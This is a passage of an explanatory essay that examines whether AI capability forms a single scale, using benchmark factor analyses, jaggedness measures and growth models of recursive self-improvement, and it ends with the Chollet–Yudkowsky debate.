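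On this scale the original GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65, but these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is about 1.7 times as capable. The predicted benchmark scores stay the same if we add 10 to every C and D, or if we double every C and D and halve every α, so Ho and colleagues had to fix the zero and the unit by choosing one benchmark as a reference. This makes the index a bit like the Celsius scale. We can still compare the sizes of two gaps, provided the S-shaped curve is right.

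The result still depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the models haven't changed.

They also say that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula assumes a strong form of dominance, in which a model with a higher C should score higher on *every* benchmark, so we can judge the single scale by how often it gets scores wrong. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test.

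### Newer models are better at everything

A newer model is usually trained with more computing power and more data of nearly every kind, and a larger team works on fixing its weaknesses. These differences alone could produce a general factor. Suppose two tests have nothing in common, and four models score as follows.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 20 | 30 |
| Older model B | 30 | 20 |
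| Newer model C | 70 | 80 |
| Newer model D | 80 | 70 |

Within each generation, the model that scores higher on one test scores lower on the other. But across all four models, scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.92, and the first principal component explains 96% of the variance.

Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. These correlations partly reflect when the models were released, since Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor.

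Zhu and Krakauer both removed the trend and found that the general factor was weaker but still there. For each benchmark, they estimated the score expected of a model from a given date, then analysed only how far each model fell above or below it. In Krakauer's data, the first component fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, the first factor fell from about 75% of the variance that the tests share to about 60%.

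A believer in the ladder could object that this correction removes too much. If general ability has risen year by year, subtracting the effect of the date discards what we want to measure, and Zhu accepts that the trend includes real progress. The correction may also remove too little, because models released in the same month can differ enormously in budget, and a rich developer can afford to be better at everything. We can't tell from the correction which of these problems matters more.

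Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor has been breaking up as developers specialize. On five tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from the next six months, but each group had only seven models. The figure for later models was 64%, based on only four models and fewer tests.

Krakauer also subtracts the general component from the scores and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is mostly a result of the subtraction, so it isn't evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. A model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others, so removing the average from five equally related tests leaves correlations that average −0.25. Individual correlations may still be meaningful, such as the close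 link that remains between hard mathematics and hard science.

### Thomson's overlapping abilities

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without one ability underlying them all. So even if the tests still correlated at 0.8 after we removed every effect of date and budget, that wouldn't prove they share a single underlying ability.

Suppose AI models have six small abilities that vary independently of one another: recalling facts, following instructions, keeping track of a long text, doing arithmetic, noticing mistakes and writing clearly. Test A draws equally on all of them except the first, test B on all except the second, and test C on all except the third. Each test uses five abilities, and any two tests have four in common, so the correlation between any two tests is 4/5, or 0.8. The first component accounts for 87% of the variance, as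 in the first example, but here there is no general ability and the tests correlate only because they overlap.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. If a mind has thousands of small abilities and each test draws on a random 80% of them, the tests will correlate at about 0.8. Krakauer explains that psychologists therefore distinguish between *g* as a statistical regularity in the scores, which almost everyone accepts, and *g* as a single capacity that causes the regularity, which Thomson's followers deny.

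We could tell the two explanations apart by improving an ability and seeing which scores rise. If one ability lies behind the tests, improving it raises all three scores. In Thomson's version, improving arithmetic raises all three, but improving the recall of facts raises only B and C. A fourth test that needs a seventh ability might not improve at all, however high the other scores go.

This only partly weakens the case for the ladder. When tests overlap heavily, most improvements help with most tests, so an AI that keeps improving will do so quite broadly. But we can no longer be sure that it will also improve at tasks unlike those on the tests.

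### Weaknesses that a general factor can hide

A general factor describes how models differ from each other. If every model fails a test completely, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything, and the analysis doesn't detect the failure. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes this point formally: an ability can't show up as a dimension if no benchmark tests it or if models hardly differ on it. So even the strongest possible general factor is compatible with large weaknesses that all models share.

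Researchers call such unevenness jaggedness. A jagged system gets superhuman results on some tasks and poor ones on others that people find no harder. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure it in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. They limit the result to between -3 and 3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a system with the same result on every task gets 0, whether that result is above or below the human average.

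Their worked example uses two tasks, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both, by 2.29 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles, and the index fell to 0.91.

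Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks couldn't show much about a trend. The drop is also partly artificial, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 in mathematics and so had almost no room to improve there, while it had plenty on the puzzles. A model with perfect marks on both would have an index of about 0.47, however uneven its abilities were beyond the range of the tests.

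The best evidence of jaggedness comes from tasks that people find easy. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the research institute Stanford HAI, notes that an AI system won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But in the same survey, the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

Haznitrama and colleagues, who found a general factor explaining 75% of the variance, then gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes. The player opens boxes until they find it, then looks for the next token, and loses points for opening boxes that can't contain it. Eleven people scored 0.96 on an easy picture version and 0.88 on a hard one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with only pictures, and 0.99 with an added verbal description that contained no new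 information. GPT-5 did better than a small group of people on abstract pattern puzzles in text form, getting 54% right compared with their 43%. Models' scores on the picture version of those puzzles barely correlated (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the models in the clock test are no longer the newest, and the models of late 2026 may not have the same weaknesses. Such gaps can close fast. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on the visual puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%. Epoch AI also mentions a selection effect, since benchmarks on which the top models do badly tend to attract attention. The number of easy tasks that AI is known to fail depends partly on how hard people look for them.

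The results do show that a strong general factor and glaring weaknesses can exist together, and they are a problem for using a single scale to compare AI with people. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, whoever has the higher ability should score higher on every benchmark. But GPT-5 beat people at text puzzles and lost to them at finding tokens in pictures, so no pair of ability scores, one for GPT-5 and one for people, can produce both results.

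The ladder picture depends on putting people and machines on the same scale, with the supposed threshold somewhere near the human level. A single number works fairly well for comparing language models with each other, but much less well for measuring how far they are from humans.

### As real as strength

Scott Alexander's comparison with physical strength, on Astral Codex Ten, is the best reply to people who think that all this makes intelligence an illusion. He notes that people's scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strength of their two hands correlates at 0.76. Nobody thinks strength is a myth because one hand is sometimes weaker than the other. Arm strength is related to grip strength and to winning fights. If it weren't, we could reasonably drop the word "strength".

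The median correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's data is 0.73, so by this standard, general ability in AI models is about as real as strength in people. Critics who call the phrase "more capable model" meaningless want more precision than we expect of most ordinary words.

But the comparison also shows how much a correlation depends on who is being compared. Strong arms and strong legs go together in people because the same hormones, food, illnesses and habits affect most muscles in the body. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, but it can't open a jar. If we measured people and forklifts together, "strength" would be a much less useful word. Language models resemble one another far more than they resemble us, because developers build most of them in similar ways and train them on similar text.

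Strength also has more than one kind of cause. Steroids make nearly every muscle grow, while squeezing a hand gripper every evening mostly improves grip. Bodybuilders can become strong all over by taking steroids or by training each muscle separately, and we couldn't tell from a table of their test results which they had done.

### What pushes the scores up

Epoch AI draws the same distinction for AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

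AI abilities have sometimes risen together and sometimes not. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go but couldn't do anything else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialized programs at one language task after another.

Epoch AI's data contains a small hint of the contingent world. On the largest component after the general one, models score higher if they are good at long computer tasks and lower if they are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest were all from Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding, and that work had apparently not made them exceptional at mathematics. Epoch acknowledges that this evidence is thin, because the component is only just larger than chance would produce. A stronger sign may be that developers spend heavily on training material for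 particular industries, which would be odd if one general ability were enough for all of them.

The ladder argument is much stronger in a deep world, where an AI that learned how to raise the one underlying ability would improve at everything, including at raising that ability further. In a contingent world, the AI would have to find data and training methods for each kind of work, and could improve quickly in some fields while barely improving in others. Most real improvements probably fall in between, as in Thomson's example.

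Even if AI abilities rise together entirely because of one general factor, that wouldn't show that AI can keep improving itself. People were working to raise the scores throughout the period these studies cover. The general factor might keep rising once AI has to do that work, or it might stop.

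## How a self-improvement loop could create a threshold

If an AI builds its own successors, progress might speed up, stay steady or slow down, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next. Philosophers and economists have written equations for this process, and many of them have a threshold. The threshold is usually a certain strength of that effect, not a level of intelligence that a mind has to reach.

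### Effort divided by resistance

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposes a formula for how fast a system's intelligence rises:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. *Recalcitrance* is the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If people put in 20 units of effort a year and each unit of intelligence takes 5, intelligence rises by 4 units a year.

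Once an AI does this work itself, the effort depends on its intelligence, I. Suppose the effort equals I and recalcitrance stays at 5. Intelligence then rises at a rate of I/5, or 20% a year. This is exponential growth, like compound interest, so the yearly gain gets bigger while the percentage stays the same.

Bostrom also considers a more explosive case, in which recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I divided by 1/I, or I², so a system that is twice as intelligent improves four times as fast. In Bostrom's example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

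To argue that improvement gets easier, Bostrom supposes that computer systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Since each doubling adds more capacity than the last, constant effort would mean that each unit of improvement takes less effort than before. Thorstad objects that doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double its intelligence, and that the effort wasn't constant. By one economic estimate, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

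In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) points out that recalcitrance could rise with intelligence instead. If effort is 2I + 1 and recalcitrance is I + 1, the rate of improvement is 1.5 when I is 1, about 1.91 when I is 10, and 1.99 when I is 100. Even an extremely intelligent system gains fewer than 2 units a year, so growth becomes roughly linear rather than exponential.

Benthall argues that recalcitrance is high by looking at prediction, which most other intellectual work relies on. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. But accuracy has an upper limit, hardware limits speed, and a system has no intelligent way to choose its initial assumptions before it has any data. It also can't get new data just by rewriting its own code.

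Benthall's argument seems right about a program that can only edit itself, but AI companies can buy chips and collect data. Also, the limits on accuracy and speed matter only to a system close to them, and Benthall doesn't estimate how close any system is.

Benthall also objects that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, so whether recalcitrance rises or falls can depend on the scale we choose.

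### The loop gain

Economists avoid this problem by measuring research output. Let A be the amount of research that AI can do in a year on a fixed stock of computers. If better software lets the same computers run twice as many equally good artificial researchers, A doubles.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, traces the usual equation to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. In terms of the growth rate of A, it is

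growth rate of A = c × effort^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. If λ is 0.7, twice the effort gives only about 1.6 times the pace, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve.

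When AI does all the research, effort is proportional to A. We can put A in place of effort, and let c absorb any constant:

growth rate of A = c × A^λ / A^β = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises. If they are equal, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is larger, the growth rate rises with A, so progress keeps accelerating.

The *loop gain*, r = λ/β, is below 1 in the first case, exactly 1 in the second and above 1 in the third. To see what it measures, suppose that effort doubles once and stays there. The pace jumps by a factor of 2^λ, then falls as the remaining ideas get harder to find. It is back where it started when A^β has also risen by a factor of 2^λ, which means that A has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/β). So one doubling of effort buys r doublings of output before research returns to its old pace. (Ord's paper uses the letter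 r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point but is otherwise a different number.)

The table shows how long successive doublings of A take if the first one takes a year.

| Loop gain | λ and β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 0.7 and 1 | 1.23 years | 1.52 years | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| r = 1 | equal | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
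| r = 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.93 years | 0.87 years | 0.54 years | 7.5 years |

Suppose a company with r = 0.7 doubles its stock of computers, which doubles the research effort its AI can supply. The extra research improves the software enough to increase research effort by another 0.7 of a doubling. That increase leads to a further 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of a doubling, then 0.343, and so on. The total, S, satisfies S = 1 + 0.7S, so S = 1/0.3, or about 3.3 doublings. Doubling the computers therefore increases research effort about tenfold.

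With r = 1.2, the terms are 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. One push is enough to keep the process going, so r = 1 is a threshold in a fairly strict sense. With r = 0.7, one push has produced a total of 3.3 doublings by the time the pace has dropped back. In the equation, AI research still continues after that, but more and more slowly.

Human history may contain an example of a loop with r above 1. More people had more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. According to Forethought, starting from about 200 million people in the year 0, the world's population took 1,100 years to double, then 660, 140, 60 and 40. Thorstad uses the same history as a warning. A 1960 model extended the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, which suggests that r can fall after centuries above 1. The United Nations projection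 that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### A loop without a ladder

The equation for A doesn't require any researcher to become more intelligent. A could keep doubling because software improvements make the same artificial researcher cheaper to run, letting a company run a thousand copies, then two thousand, then four thousand. Ord says that a model like this describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". The model doesn't depend on ranking minds, so the objections to a single scale of intelligence don't affect it.

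Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether numbers can substitute for ability. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so the model uses two quantities. *Efficiency* is the amount of work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks it can do at all.

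Efficiency and capability can each hold the other back. If AI can do only half the tasks, people have to do the rest, and in Tadepalli's model even unlimited AI labour raises research output to only about six times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If capability improves and efficiency doesn't, the company has to spread the same computers over more and more tasks. Efficiency and capability therefore have separate loop gains, and the smaller one determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

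Tadepalli's model reintroduces ability, but only ability at AI research. In the model, acceleration can sustain itself even if AI never takes over the research completely, as long as the share of tasks that people do shrinks fast enough.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates self-improvement from general intelligence. It distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. Its condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms includes only the narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms have to keep improving them, and that effect could weaken if, for example, other kinds of work lack training data.

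This version of self-improvement is much easier to defend than Good's, but it doesn't lead to superintelligence by itself.

### What it takes to reach infinity

In the table, with r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.933 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 years, and A grows without limit as year 15 approaches. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and Ord calls growth of this kind *singular*.

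With an equation of the form c × A^(λ − β), any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result comes from the form of the equation. If the growth rate rises only as the logarithm of A, it goes up by the same amount each time A doubles. Because the rate never stops rising, growth is faster than any exponential, but A is finite on every date. This could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers increased.

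The range between exponential and singular growth becomes much wider once we allow for the time each improvement takes. After an AI designs a successor, the successor still needs training and testing before it can start work. Ord compares this to the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so it gets louder in steps of that length. Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time*, and in AI research it might be months.

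Suppose A starts at 2 and increases by A² each cycle. It goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. If improvement were continuous and A² were its yearly rate, A would reach infinity after six months. But if each cycle takes a year, A is only 6 after one year. It still grows very quickly, but it is finite after any number of years.

For A to reach infinity by a certain date, infinitely many cycles have to fit in before that date. This is possible if the cycles take 1/2 of a year, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, because these times add up to one year. If the cycles instead take 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, these times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. This is because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.

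Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when the cycle times add up to a finite total and A grows past every limit as the cycles continue. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the cycle times shrink as 1/n, A never reaches infinity in finite time, even if every cycle multiplies A by 2^A. But if they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, adding only 1/n to A in the nth cycle is enough.

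The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 that would meet both conditions. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. In reality, people would still have to build chip factories. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each cycle of improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that progress would accelerate as AI shortens the cycle, continue at a fast exponential rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

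This is a good argument against infinite growth, which Ord doubts anyone working on the subject expects, but a weaker one against enormous growth. With r = 1.2, the thirty-seventh doubling of A is the first to take less than a month, and by the time it begins, A has already grown nearly 70-billion-fold. Other limits would probably have stopped the process long before then. Stronger loops would reach the minimum generation time sooner.

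Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't tell us whether growth is singular. Suppose AI progress went from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%. If the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would still be finite in every month, though many people would take the early measurements as a sign of a coming singularity.

### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most systematic attack on the idea of explosive growth. Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours, causing a break in human history. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and that its defenders need to show rapid growth would last. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

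One defence is Chalmers's argument that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him yet unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that intelligence was responsible.

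Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, just as people fishing in a pond that is never restocked catch the easy fish first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad says handing the work to AI wouldn't help much, because the problems are hard no matter who works on them.

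This shows that β is above zero, but the loop gain depends on how β compares with λ. Thorstad's own example of computer chips illustrates the difference. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over the same period, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If better chips had translated fully into more chip research, r would have been about 5, so the loop gain can be well above 1 even when research productivity falls steeply.

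But Thorstad has other reasons to doubt that better chips could translate fully into more research. New chip plants cost billions of dollars, circuits overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Any part of the process that is hard to improve can also become a bottleneck. If nine-tenths of a computation became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only ten times faster.

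Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck can turn what looks like an explosion into a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training an AI involves two processes that cost $1 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI keeps halving the cost of that process, the total falls from $2 million to $1.5 million, then $1.25 million, and so on, but never below $1 million. The process AI improves might meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration the whole time, but training as a whole would never become more than twice as efficient.

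Thorstad's last reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance, for instance in the ratings of chess and Go programs. This reason is weaker than it looks because, as Ord points out, chess ratings are logarithmic. A fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning against a given opponent by a fixed factor, so we could just as well say that chess programs have improved exponentially. In any case, the relevant measure for the equation in A is how much AI research gets done.

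Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that accelerating growth would continue over many orders of magnitude, and the history of population supports them. They are much weaker reasons to doubt a burst of rapid progress. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

### Speed-ups without a runaway loop

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make AI progress much faster. Suppose a company's computing power doubles g times a year, and its software efficiency doubles s times a year. If AI does all the research and can use all this computing power, research effort doubles g + s times a year. Each of these doublings yields r doublings of efficiency, so

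s = r(g + s), which gives s = rg / (1 − r).

Without the feedback, s would be rg, so the loop makes software progress 1/(1 − r) times as fast. That is twice as fast if r is 0.5, about 3.3 times if r is 0.7, and ten times if r is 0.9.

Tom Davidson of Forethought has built a calculator for this situation, and reports in *Speed-up calculator* that rough best guesses gave software progress 3.3 times as fast as today's. This figure includes both the effect of the loop and the effect of replacing human researchers with artificial ones, whose numbers and quality can grow faster. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growing computing power for the other half, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

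This kind of speed-up doesn't build on itself, and progress gradually slows if people stop adding computers. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into each year, and Ord notes that this could bring many of the dangers of an explosion without changing the basic shape of the curve.

It also makes the threshold at r = 1 less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose two loops both have β = 0.9, but r is 0.98 in one and 1.02 in the other. If the first doubling of A takes a year in both, ten doublings take about 10.6 years in the weaker loop and 9.5 in the stronger. Growth will eventually become very slow in the weaker loop and run away in the stronger. But A has to grow far more than a thousandfold before the difference becomes obvious, so nobody in the laboratory would notice when r passed 1.

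So far we have assumed that the stock of computers is fixed or grows at a steady rate. But better AI also earns money, which can pay for more computers, and AI could help to design better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if all these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Ord's doubts about generation times apply to this singularity too. But the result means that acceleration could still sustain itself if the software loop has an r below 1, though loops that depend on building factories and power stations will take longer.

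### Three different thresholds

Cunningham and colleagues complain that people often treat the full automation of AI research as if it guaranteed acceleration, and they give Good's argument as an example. People who talk about "the threshold" may mean any of these:

- **Self-sustaining gain.** The loop gain passes 1, so each round of improvement more than pays for the next.
- **Singular growth.** Some measure of AI heads for infinity by a particular date.
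- **A fixed level of ability.** AI becomes able to do something specific, such as all of AI research, or everything on a list of tasks as well as the best humans.

AI could reach a given level of ability without self-sustaining gain. In the table, the loop with r = 0.7 still multiplies research output a thousandfold in 30 years, which might be enough to reach that level. Conversely, a loop with r above 1 could hit a ceiling before AI got there.

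Even singular growth needn't take AI to a given level of ability, because some measures can go to infinity while ability improves only slightly. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of task, this time goes to infinity, even if the success rate has only risen from 99% to 100% and the system is no better at other tasks. Unlimited computing efficiency might likewise leave AI mediocre at work that nobody has a clear way to score.

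A fixed level of ability can, however, help bring about self-sustaining gain. The equation with r assumes that AI does all the research. If AI supplies a share s of the total effort, and people could do the same work, 1% more AI labour raises the total by only s%. The gain around the loop is then s × r. If r is 2, the gain passes 1 once AI supplies more than half of the research effort. If r is 1.2, it passes 1 at about 83%, and if r is 0.9, it stays below 1 even when AI does all the research.

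## Whether intelligence grows inside a mind or around it

The growth equations describe how much research AI does. They look the same whether one machine is rewriting itself or thousands of programs are working in a laboratory full of people. The ladder picture is more specific: a mind uses its own intelligence to raise its own intelligence. Some critics disagree, saying that a mind gets most of its ability from its surroundings, including its tools, its culture and the other minds it works with. If they are right, a mind could be highly intelligent and still lack the means to make itself more intelligent.

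### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017). Chollet's argument goes roughly like this:

1. No intelligence is truly general. An octopus's intelligence is specialized for being an octopus, and a human's for being human.
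2. A mind needs the right surroundings to develop. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, don't acquire language.
3. So improving the brain alone achieves little, just as a factory doesn't produce more if only its conveyor belt speeds up. People with very high IQs don't take over the world.
4. No person can build an intelligence greater than their own. Civilization may manage it, using billions of brains along with books and computers, but the resulting AI won't be able to do it alone either.
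5. Civilization has been improving itself for thousands of years, and its progress has been roughly linear.

Chollet's claim that progress is linear is an argument that recursive self-improvement is weak. Yudkowsky replies that world economic output has grown exponentially, and he guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress fiftyfold. The rest of Chollet's argument is that the ladder misdescribes how intelligence grows.

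To show that no intelligence is general, Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem. It says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when we average over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that this average includes a vast number of worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one of those. He gives the example of predicting coin flips. One rule always says that heads has a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular biased coin and poor for most others. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at

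(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before the first flip, and at 151/227, or about 67%, after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred flips, it does almost as well on the 73% coin as the rule made for that coin, and it can also handle a coin that lands on heads 7% of the time. But if a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule never learns the pattern, while a person soon does. Yudkowsky concludes that we can put learners in a rough order of generality, at least for worlds like ours.

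This is a good answer to the theorem. The general learner does slightly worse than the fixed rule on that rule's own coin, so it doesn't dominate, but it gains a lot elsewhere.

Yudkowsky says that children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to build brains that could develop without them. That doesn't mean such a brain is impossible. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and far surpassed human players in three days. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had started from a large collection of human games.

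AlphaGo Zero shows that a learner can sometimes do without human culture, but it is weaker evidence that one can do without a helpful environment, because Go is about as helpful as an environment can be. The rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games, and each game has a clear winner. Mathematics has some of the same advantages, since software can check a proof. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, mentions a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that software can check. There is no comparable way to check whether a company's strategy is good.

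As for people with high IQs, Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. We can therefore learn little from the range of human ability about what larger differences could do. He asks why we shouldn't also conclude that no human can reach the Moon, since even the smartest chimpanzees have failed to build rockets.

Chollet could answer that no human can reach the Moon alone either. Civilization built the rockets, and Chollet says that a smart person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". Yet culture isn't enough without the right brain. Kanzi, the ape in Bostrom's talk, lived among people who worked hard to teach him, but he learned only about 200 symbols. The brain and its surroundings each limit what the other can contribute, so neither Chollet nor Bostrom can explain human achievements with only one of them.

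Yudkowsky also doubts that a single AI would need a civilization's help to build a better one. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who played together online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech connects them so slowly. The game shows that one mind can sometimes think better than a crowd, but not that it can do without what the crowd makes. Kasparov needed only a board and time to think, while an AI developer also needs chips, data and the results of long experiments.

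### A rounder ball

Chollet's more recent view is different. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet says people wrongly imagine intelligence as something like height, with no upper limit. Chollet calls it a "conversion ratio", which is roughly how much skill a learner gets from a given amount of experience. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where eventually the ball is so nearly round that more work makes little difference.

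The idea of a limit has a mathematical basis. Genewein and colleagues explain that theorists can define an ideal learner, which learns more from the same data than any real system can. We can't tell from this definition how close humans are to the ideal.

A limit on how much an AI can learn from each example doesn't limit how skilful it can become. Suppose an AI learns half as much from each example as an ideal learner would. Perfecting it could only double that amount, but a thousand copies could collect a thousand times as many examples. Even an ideal learner could get far more skilful by gathering more experience, and more powerful by running more copies.

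According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of a podcast interview, Chollet now predicts AGI by 2030 and runs a laboratory that aims to remove humans from the loop of continuous improvement. In 2017 he thought that a superhuman AI would be no more able than we are to develop something greater than itself. If the summary is accurate, he now thinks that AI can improve without us up to a point, which is closer to saying that recursive self-improvement has a limit than that it is impossible.

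### Could a person with an IQ of 300 make one with 350?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2021), in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, asks what recursive self-improvement would look like in people. He uses IQ because believers in an intelligence explosion tend to assume that a single number can capture intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 300 would work out how to raise the IQ of a person like themselves to 350, and that person would then work out how to get to 400. But many people already have IQs of 130, and some have IQs of 160, and none of them knows how to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier.

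Being intelligent is different from knowing how to produce intelligence. This is a difficulty for the ladder model, because Good treats that knowledge as part of intelligence.

But much of the trouble is that brains are hard to experiment on. We can't copy a person, change one connection in the copy's brain and see which of the two does better. Even if we could safely change a newborn's brain, we would have to wait years to find out whether the change had worked. AI developers can copy a model exactly, change how they train it and keep whichever version does better, much as one of Hanson's readers suggested. They have made AI models much more capable over the past decade, presumably without any rise in their own IQs. So our lack of a method for improving people is poor evidence that software can't be improved methodically.

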